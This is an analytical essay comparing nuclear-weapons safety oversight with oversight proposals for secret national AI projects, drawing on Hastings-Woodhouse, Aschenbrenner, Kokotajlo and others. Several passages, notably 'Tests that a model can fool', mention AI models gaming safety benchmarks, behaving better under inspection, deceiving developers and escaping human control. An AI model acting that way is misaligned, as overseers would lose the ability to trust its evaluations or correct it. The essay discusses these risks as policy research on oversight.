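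Some months later, the team asks to give the model more computing power so it can run its own experiments. An engineer objects that nobody will be able to check the work. (Hastings-Woodhouse points out that research running 30 times faster could need 30 times as many hours of review.) Her manager disagrees, so she files a formal dissent. Three experts, ideally from outside her chain of command, consider it. A representative can argue her case so that she stays anonymous. The experts must try to settle the question, not just note her concern, and she can appeal. The board then votes on the request.

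Several of these steps have nuclear precedents. The safety cases resemble the AEC's hazards reports on planned reactors, and the checkpoints resemble SUBSAFE's reviews before sea trials. Naval Reactors also has a formal process for dissent. Letting a junior employee stop the work is newer, at least for secret weapons programs. Hastings-Woodhouse borrows the idea from Toyota, where anyone on the assembly line can pull a cord to stop production.

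### Objections to the plan

A board like this needs members who understand how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and there may be too few of them. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that expertise is harder to define in AI risk than in nuclear safety. She suggests recruiting from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and from people who test defense systems. She also cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, and those who had were more worried. She takes this as a reason to require board members to know the subject specifically. Someone who thinks the worry is mistaken could object that this requirement would fill the board with people who share it. The survey can't resolve that disagreement because it doesn't show whether learning the concepts makes people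 worry or whether worried people are more likely to learn them.

The board might also come to share the project's goals. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that, without safeguards, the organization's incentives will favor people who think the risks are low. She proposes recruiting board members with no ties to the AI companies and keeping the risk team separate from the people who want to train the next model. She would also keep the office that tracks foreign progress separate from them, so that nobody exaggerates China's lead to justify going faster. These measures would help against pressure from inside the project, but would do less against a president who nominated loyal members or left seats empty, as has happened at the nuclear board.

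The most common objection to such a plan is that it would slow the project down while a rival catches up. Hastings-Woodhouse mostly accepts the delay. Nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for a model much more capable than today's, so following her rules would probably mean pausing until someone does. She argues that a single government project could at least set one standard for stopping without letting the least careful American company get ahead. To deal with foreign rivals, she wants good intelligence on what they have really achieved, a plan for telling China about a pause, and technology for checking whether each side is keeping to an agreement. Whether this is enough depends on how dangerous the next model is and how close the rival is. The board might also accept a weak safety case rather than stop the project for years.

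An insider might use the emergency stop to sabotage the project. Requiring senior approval for any stop longer than an hour would limit the damage. Hastings-Woodhouse also considers letting staff only request a pause, which would make sabotage harder but delay the response if the model really were escaping.

She is least able to answer the worry about power. A successful project would give enormous power to whoever controlled it, and a board that could veto its work would also be powerful. She would limit the board to technical safety and leave strategy and diplomacy to others, but she concedes that these overlap. For example, members who fear that China is ahead may tolerate more risk. She leaves the project's overall power outside the scope of her paper, except to recommend an emergency plan in case some of the project's staff try to seize control.

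### Rival proposals

Some researchers think no amount of oversight could make such a project acceptable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways the world might handle advanced AI. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers human extinction a likely result of building superhuman AI with current methods. They grant that a US national project would make it easier to impose safeguards and to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. But they see a high risk of losing control of the AI, of war, and of a lasting bad regime. They want governments to build an "off switch," meaning the legal and technical ability to monitor and stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and they expect the world will eventually need to use it.

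All six kinds of nuclear oversight worked inside one country's program, so none closely resembles an off switch. The nearest precedents are arms control agreements, under which inspectors measure uranium enrichment and sensors around the world monitor for nuclear tests. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that AI would be harder to inspect, since a visitor to a data center would find no physical trace showing whether a computation was allowed. She too wants research on the problem, perhaps at a Department of Energy national laboratory. The two proposals therefore have more in common than their conclusions suggest. If Barnett and Scher are right about the danger, a board that honestly followed Hastings-Woodhouse's rules should reach the same conclusion and refuse to continue, though they doubt that a country in a race would let it.

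Anthropic favors giving outside evaluators deep access to its private information. It wants them to be expert and independent, with no equity in the company, and to publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. It is working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio. Evaluators who work inside the company resemble the nuclear board's resident inspectors, but they are there at the company's invitation.

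Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that the discussion of auditors is ahead of the science. An auditor can check a company's accounts because there are settled rules for what the accounts should contain. AI companies do not make standardized safety claims that an auditor could verify, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety benchmark only because its training taught it to game the test. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on experts' opaque judgment, and that much more of the evidence should therefore be public.

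Her approach resembles that of Bethe and later the Livermore physicists, who eventually published their reasoning about whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere so that others could check it. Cotra's critics could object that publishing evidence about a model might also reveal how to build it, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. Bethe had an easier task because he could explain why air would not burn without explaining how to make a bomb.

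## How far the nuclear record applies to AI

Designers and critics of secret AI projects both cite nuclear history, usually as evidence about secrecy. But the weapons plants were also rushed, set their own safety rules and used technology that nobody yet understood well. If those conditions, rather than secrecy, caused the accidents, an open AI project could have similar accidents and a secret one could avoid them.

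### Secrecy, hurry and self-regulation

The table compares six cases, two of them from programs that were not secret.

| Case | Secret | Self-regulated | Unusual hurry | New technology | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, 1944–1947 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large iodine releases |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fallout on inhabited islands |
| Windscale, 1957 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reactor fire |
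| Navy reactors, since 1955 | Mostly | Mostly | Less | At first | No reported reactor accident |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No | No | Disputed | No | Partial meltdown |
| Challenger, 1986 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Loss of the shuttle and crew |

The three failures that happened under secrecy also had every other suspected cause, so we can't tell from them which cause mattered most. Challenger failed without secrecy, and the Navy's reactors have done well under it. Six cases are far too few for statistics, so examining what went wrong in each failure is more useful.

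Three Mile Island had an independent regulator and no military secrets. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at a similar reactor in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut off the emergency cooling water. An engineer at the firm that designed both reactors urged the company to warn other plants. The company still had not done so by March 1979, when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half the core melted. As at Oak Ridge, one site needed knowledge that another already had, but in this case no law or officer prevented anyone from sharing it.

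Secrecy did not cause the loss of the space shuttle Challenger either. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that cold weather might stop the rubber seals from working. NASA managers disputed the warning, and the engineers' own managers withdrew it.

The open programs explained their accidents sooner than the secret ones. A presidential commission published its findings on Three Mile Island after seven months, and another reported on Challenger in a little over four. Engineers outside the secret programs waited 30 years for the full report on Windscale and 32 for an official account of Mayak. Publishing findings did not guarantee improvement, though. NASA lost a second shuttle in 2003 after tolerating another known fault for years.

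Most of the iodine that Hanford released during the war escaped because the government was in a hurry and would not wait for the fuel to cool. Hurry also led to the flammable cartridges at Windscale. Secrecy mostly made things worse afterward, by keeping farmers, doctors and other engineers from learning what they needed to know. Oak Ridge is the clearest case of secrecy creating the hazard itself, because Los Alamos had the physics that Oak Ridge needed and the Army did not want to share it.

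Self-regulation can cause trouble even in open science. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) examines NASA's launches of plutonium-powered spacecraft and the Energy Department's collider at Brookhaven. In both cases the agency that wanted to do the work also decided whether the risk to everyone else was acceptable. American regulators often act when a private company's activity has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. The Energy Department started its collider even though one risk model's upper limit on the chance of destroying the Earth was far higher than one in a million.

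According to Johnson, courts do little to check dangerous government experiments. People can sue the federal government only where it has consented, and it has not consented to damages suits over whether an agency's experiments are too dangerous. He wants judges to hear such cases without deferring to the agency. AI companies have no such immunity, so moving their work into a government project could remove an outside check as well as add secrecy.

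### The cases that nobody knows about

Historians can study only the secret cases that governments have declassified or that someone has leaked, and these are not a random sample. Failures that made people ill or spread radioactive material were hard to hide. A review that stopped a dangerous experiment would have left only a memo in a closed file, and few reporters would have known to ask for it. This bias makes secret programs look worse than they were. But some failures are surely still missing from the record. The official count of secret radiation releases rose from twelve to several hundred once agencies searched their own files, and outsiders know little about near misses on the Navy's submarines.

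Suppose, with invented numbers, that insiders caught 90 of 100 serious hazards and missed 10, a failure rate of 10 percent. If the public eventually learned about 8 of the misses but only 9 of the catches, nearly half of the known cases would be failures. If it instead learned about 1 miss and 45 catches, about 2 percent of the known cases would be failures.

If the ignition calculation had been fatally wrong, nobody would have survived to record the failure, so human survival is almost no evidence of how carefully the physicists checked. The evidence for their care is in the calculation itself. Nuclear history can show how closed programs go wrong and how outsiders find out, but not how often either happens.

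### The case for closing AI projects

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest argument for closure. In *IV. The Project*, from his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and the leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily.

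He thinks the danger of theft is enough to justify this. Anyone who copies a model's weights has a working model, and he doubts a company could keep out Chinese intelligence without the vetting, monitoring and physical protection that a government can provide. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study that found much the same. After a theft, a careful developer's precautions would protect nobody, because the thieves would decide how much risk to take.

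The Manhattan Project's leaks suggest that secrecy may not protect an AI developer's lead for long. Ord reports an estimate that Soviet spies collected 10,000 pages of material on the bomb. He thinks an AI project as secure as Los Alamos would still leak its key ideas within about two months to two years. A developer who planned to build powerful AI first and make it safe later might therefore have almost no time to work on safety before competitors caught up.

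Withholding information can also reveal it. In 1940 Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because prominent physicists had stopped publishing. In August 1945 the US government issued a public report on the project, then removed a sentence about a reactor problem from the next version. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

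The comparison is unfair to Aschenbrenner in one way, though. The Soviets had the plans but still needed uranium and factories, and they did not test a bomb until 1949, whereas someone with stolen weights needs only enough computers to run the model. This difference is a strong reason to secure the weights, but a much weaker reason to stop outsiders from learning how dangerous the model is.

Aschenbrenner also argues that a single project would have time to be careful. Competing companies may each fear that pausing would let the others win. A merged project with a clear lead could delay its next model for, say, three months to become more confident that it was safe.

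In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson agree that merging Western AGI projects would reduce racing among Western companies. But China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the weights, and leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause. Competition also gives companies some reason to look for faults in each other's models and to publish safety research. Hadshar and Davidson consider the overall effect very uncertain, but their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power.

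Ignorance about a rival can speed up a race. Ord recounts that in 1943 American scientists knew so little about the German program that they feared Germany might poison Allied food supplies with radioactive material. They began working out how to make such weapons themselves, though Germany never got a reactor running.

Expert reviewers might get better access to secret AI projects than they have to AI companies now. JASON's members believe they are most useful on classified work. Congress could give a cleared AI board a legal right to evidence that METR sees only if a company agrees. Governments also have experience in sending secret warnings quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a channel for urgent intelligence that the United States set up in 1959. Within a year, it cut the time for a critical report to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

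But a legal right to see the evidence may not be enough. The nuclear safety board has that right, and the Department of Energy still refused it access this year.

### The case against closing them

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also used to work at OpenAI, makes the opposite argument in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expects the first company with AGI to hide it for months while using it to build something more powerful. A few dozen people would have to work out whether these systems could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. He expects very few outside experts to be invited, since any of them could leak the secret.

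These leaders would also have a strong motive to believe they had not taken huge risks. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely outcome is that the people running a superhuman system will wrongly believe it has the goals its developers intended.

He also explains why involving the president might not help. A president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down. But if the project's leaders had already briefed him and asked for help against Chinese spies, he would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor.

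A secret project can hide changes of plan as well as dangers. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, points out that the bomb's cost rose from an early guess of $400 million to about $2 billion without any public debate. The project began as a way to deter Germany, but its leaders came to assume they would use the bomb even against an enemy who had none. Scientists in Chicago tried to start a discussion about this change near the end of the war, but the people in charge never took their proposals seriously. After the war, AEC officials used secrecy to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment, so the temptation to misuse it does not depend on a wartime emergency.

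Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish their safety cases and their best internal test scores, give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to unreleased models, and let employees criticize the safety case in public. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking for danger. He once opposed openness because he thought it would make rivals race harder, but he now thinks they are already racing about as hard as they can. He also thinks China will learn most of what it wants to know by spying, and notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

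This answer works better for China than for smaller companies or criminals, who lack a comparable intelligence service and might learn a lot from published results. Kokotajlo accepts that drawback. More reviewers also don't guarantee better reviews. Bethe was more useful on the ignition question than a large group of chemists would have been, and an outsider who can only send prompts to a model may miss something obvious in its training records. Companies may also be less candid in a public safety case, as Anthropic was this August when it described how much AI was speeding up its research.

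Despite their different conclusions, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both want to keep the weights away from terrorists, and they disagree more about power than about security. Aschenbrenner objects to company heads controlling what could be the most powerful weapon in the world, and trusts the courts, the Constitution and the military chain of command to restrain a government that controls it. But the American president, who heads that chain of command, can order a nuclear launch alone, and polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with this (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Transferring control of AI from a chief executive to a president would replace one powerful individual with another, though voters could remove the president.

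### Scholars who reject or limit the comparison

Some scholars think the nuclear comparison does more harm than good. Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that people choose historical parallels that quietly reassure them, talking more about the Manhattan Project than about Hiroshima, and about an arms race that the world survived. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that the comparison draws too much attention to weapons and makes governments too hopeful about stopping the spread of models.

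The comparison is popular in Washington anyway. Gibbons quotes Chris Wright, the energy secretary, calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

These critics mostly object to using the bomb as a model for AI strategy or arms control. Comparing how insiders check the dangers of their own work requires less similarity between the technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that researchers also use nuclear history as a source of warnings, which doesn't require the technologies to be nearly the same. In the podcast conversation *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks. Overseeing weapons plants was also mainly a domestic problem.

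*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes nearly the opposite complaint to Tooze's. It warns that military users of AI are weakening the kind of risk standards that nuclear researchers first developed in the Cold War, and argues that defense systems should keep to those standards.

### No known limit on the danger

The ignition physicists could make pessimistic assumptions and still conclude that the air would not burn, because they knew a lot about how hot gas loses energy. Nobody can do a similar calculation for an advanced AI model. Kokotajlo compares the problem with rocketry, where SpaceX's new rockets still blow up even though the company has the laws of physics and decades of measurements. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a model will acquire from its training. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that making advanced AI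 safe could be anywhere from "very easy to impossible."

The closest substitute is to show that a model is too weak to cause a particular catastrophe. If it keeps failing at a necessary step even when experts help it, its goals matter less. But these tests cover only one model, and a more capable successor may succeed at that step.

People who agree to make conservative assumptions can still disagree about which assumptions are conservative. According to Ord, Fermi thought in 1939 that the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume that one would happen and take precautions. Ord has heard the same misunderstanding in discussions of AI. Developers call it conservative to assume that progress will be no faster than expected, while safety researchers mean assuming that it will be faster. A small closed team whose members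 all shared Fermi's habit might not notice that Szilard's interpretation was possible.

The lack of a calculated limit makes secret oversight harder. A few good physicists could check the ignition report line by line. Reviewers of an AI model also have to look for dangers that nobody has thought of. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) calls these "unknown unknowns" and attributes them partly to the difficulty of seeing why a model acts as it does. Searching for them requires people with many different ideas, but a secret project can admit only a few reviewers.

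### Tests that a model can fool

An AI model might behave better when an inspector is watching, whereas uranium does not. Radiation instruments can fail, and people can put them in the wrong places, as they did at Windscale, but Herbert Parker's staff at Hanford could get roughly the right reading by measuring carefully and honestly. An AI developer could be just as honest, run every planned test and still get the wrong answer. Kokotajlo worries most about failures that lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them.

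Secret AI projects are also harder to oversee because they are more likely to rely on tests written by their own staff, which their models may learn to recognize. Outsiders who brought their own tests would be harder to fool.

In another respect AI is easier to inspect. A developer can save an exact copy of a model and let a cleared reviewer replay an incident hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time, whereas nobody could repeat the Castle Bravo test to see what had gone wrong.

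### Months instead of decades

A safety finding about an AI model may be out of date as soon as the model's successor is ready, whereas Hanford's records from 1945 were still useful to scientists in the 1990s because iodine-131 had not changed. Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it. The nuclear safety board's formal process allows about a year and a half from a draft recommendation to a finished repair. An AI board that worked at that speed would often give advice about models the project had already replaced.

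AI's faster pace makes secret oversight harder, mainly because outsiders have little time to correct the insiders' mistakes. Reporters and residents eventually got Hanford's files opened, but by then the main radioactive releases were forty years old.

AI companies have usually wanted to sell their models, and once a model is public, millions of users can find faults that its developer missed. Weapons laboratories never had this help, and a model that a company keeps for its own use will not get it either.

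### Where the experts, the money and the evidence are

In 1957 Macmillan could say with some justification that all of Britain's real reactor experts worked for the organization under investigation. Today's AI experts work for several competing companies, for universities and for groups such as METR. This makes review easier, because a government could give security clearances to specialists from outside a project who already understood the technology. Hadshar and Davidson point out that merging the companies would leave fewer people with both the skill and the incentive to expose misconduct. Even now, many qualified reviewers have worked for an AI company or may want to, so a government would have to watch for conflicts of interest.

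AI companies' finances make it harder to act on a review. Tooze thinks the main difference between AI and the Manhattan Project is economic, since investors' money and borrowing drive today's AI race. He repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the bomb project would not have caused a stock market crash. A reviewer who wanted to halt a leading AI company's work would face pressure from investors as well as the military. A government project might reduce the pressure from investors, although it would probably still buy its chips and data centers from the same companies.

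Software is also harder to monitor than a weapons plant. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, found that effective controls on a technology tend to focus on physical things. He thinks a nuclear-style system could suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. Inspectors could count chips and measure a data center's electricity use, but this wouldn't show them how a model had behaved. Outsiders learned about nuclear accidents from sick fishermen, contaminated milk and strontium in Russian lakes, regardless of what governments said. If an unreleased model deceived its developers, the only evidence might be in computer records that the developers controlled.
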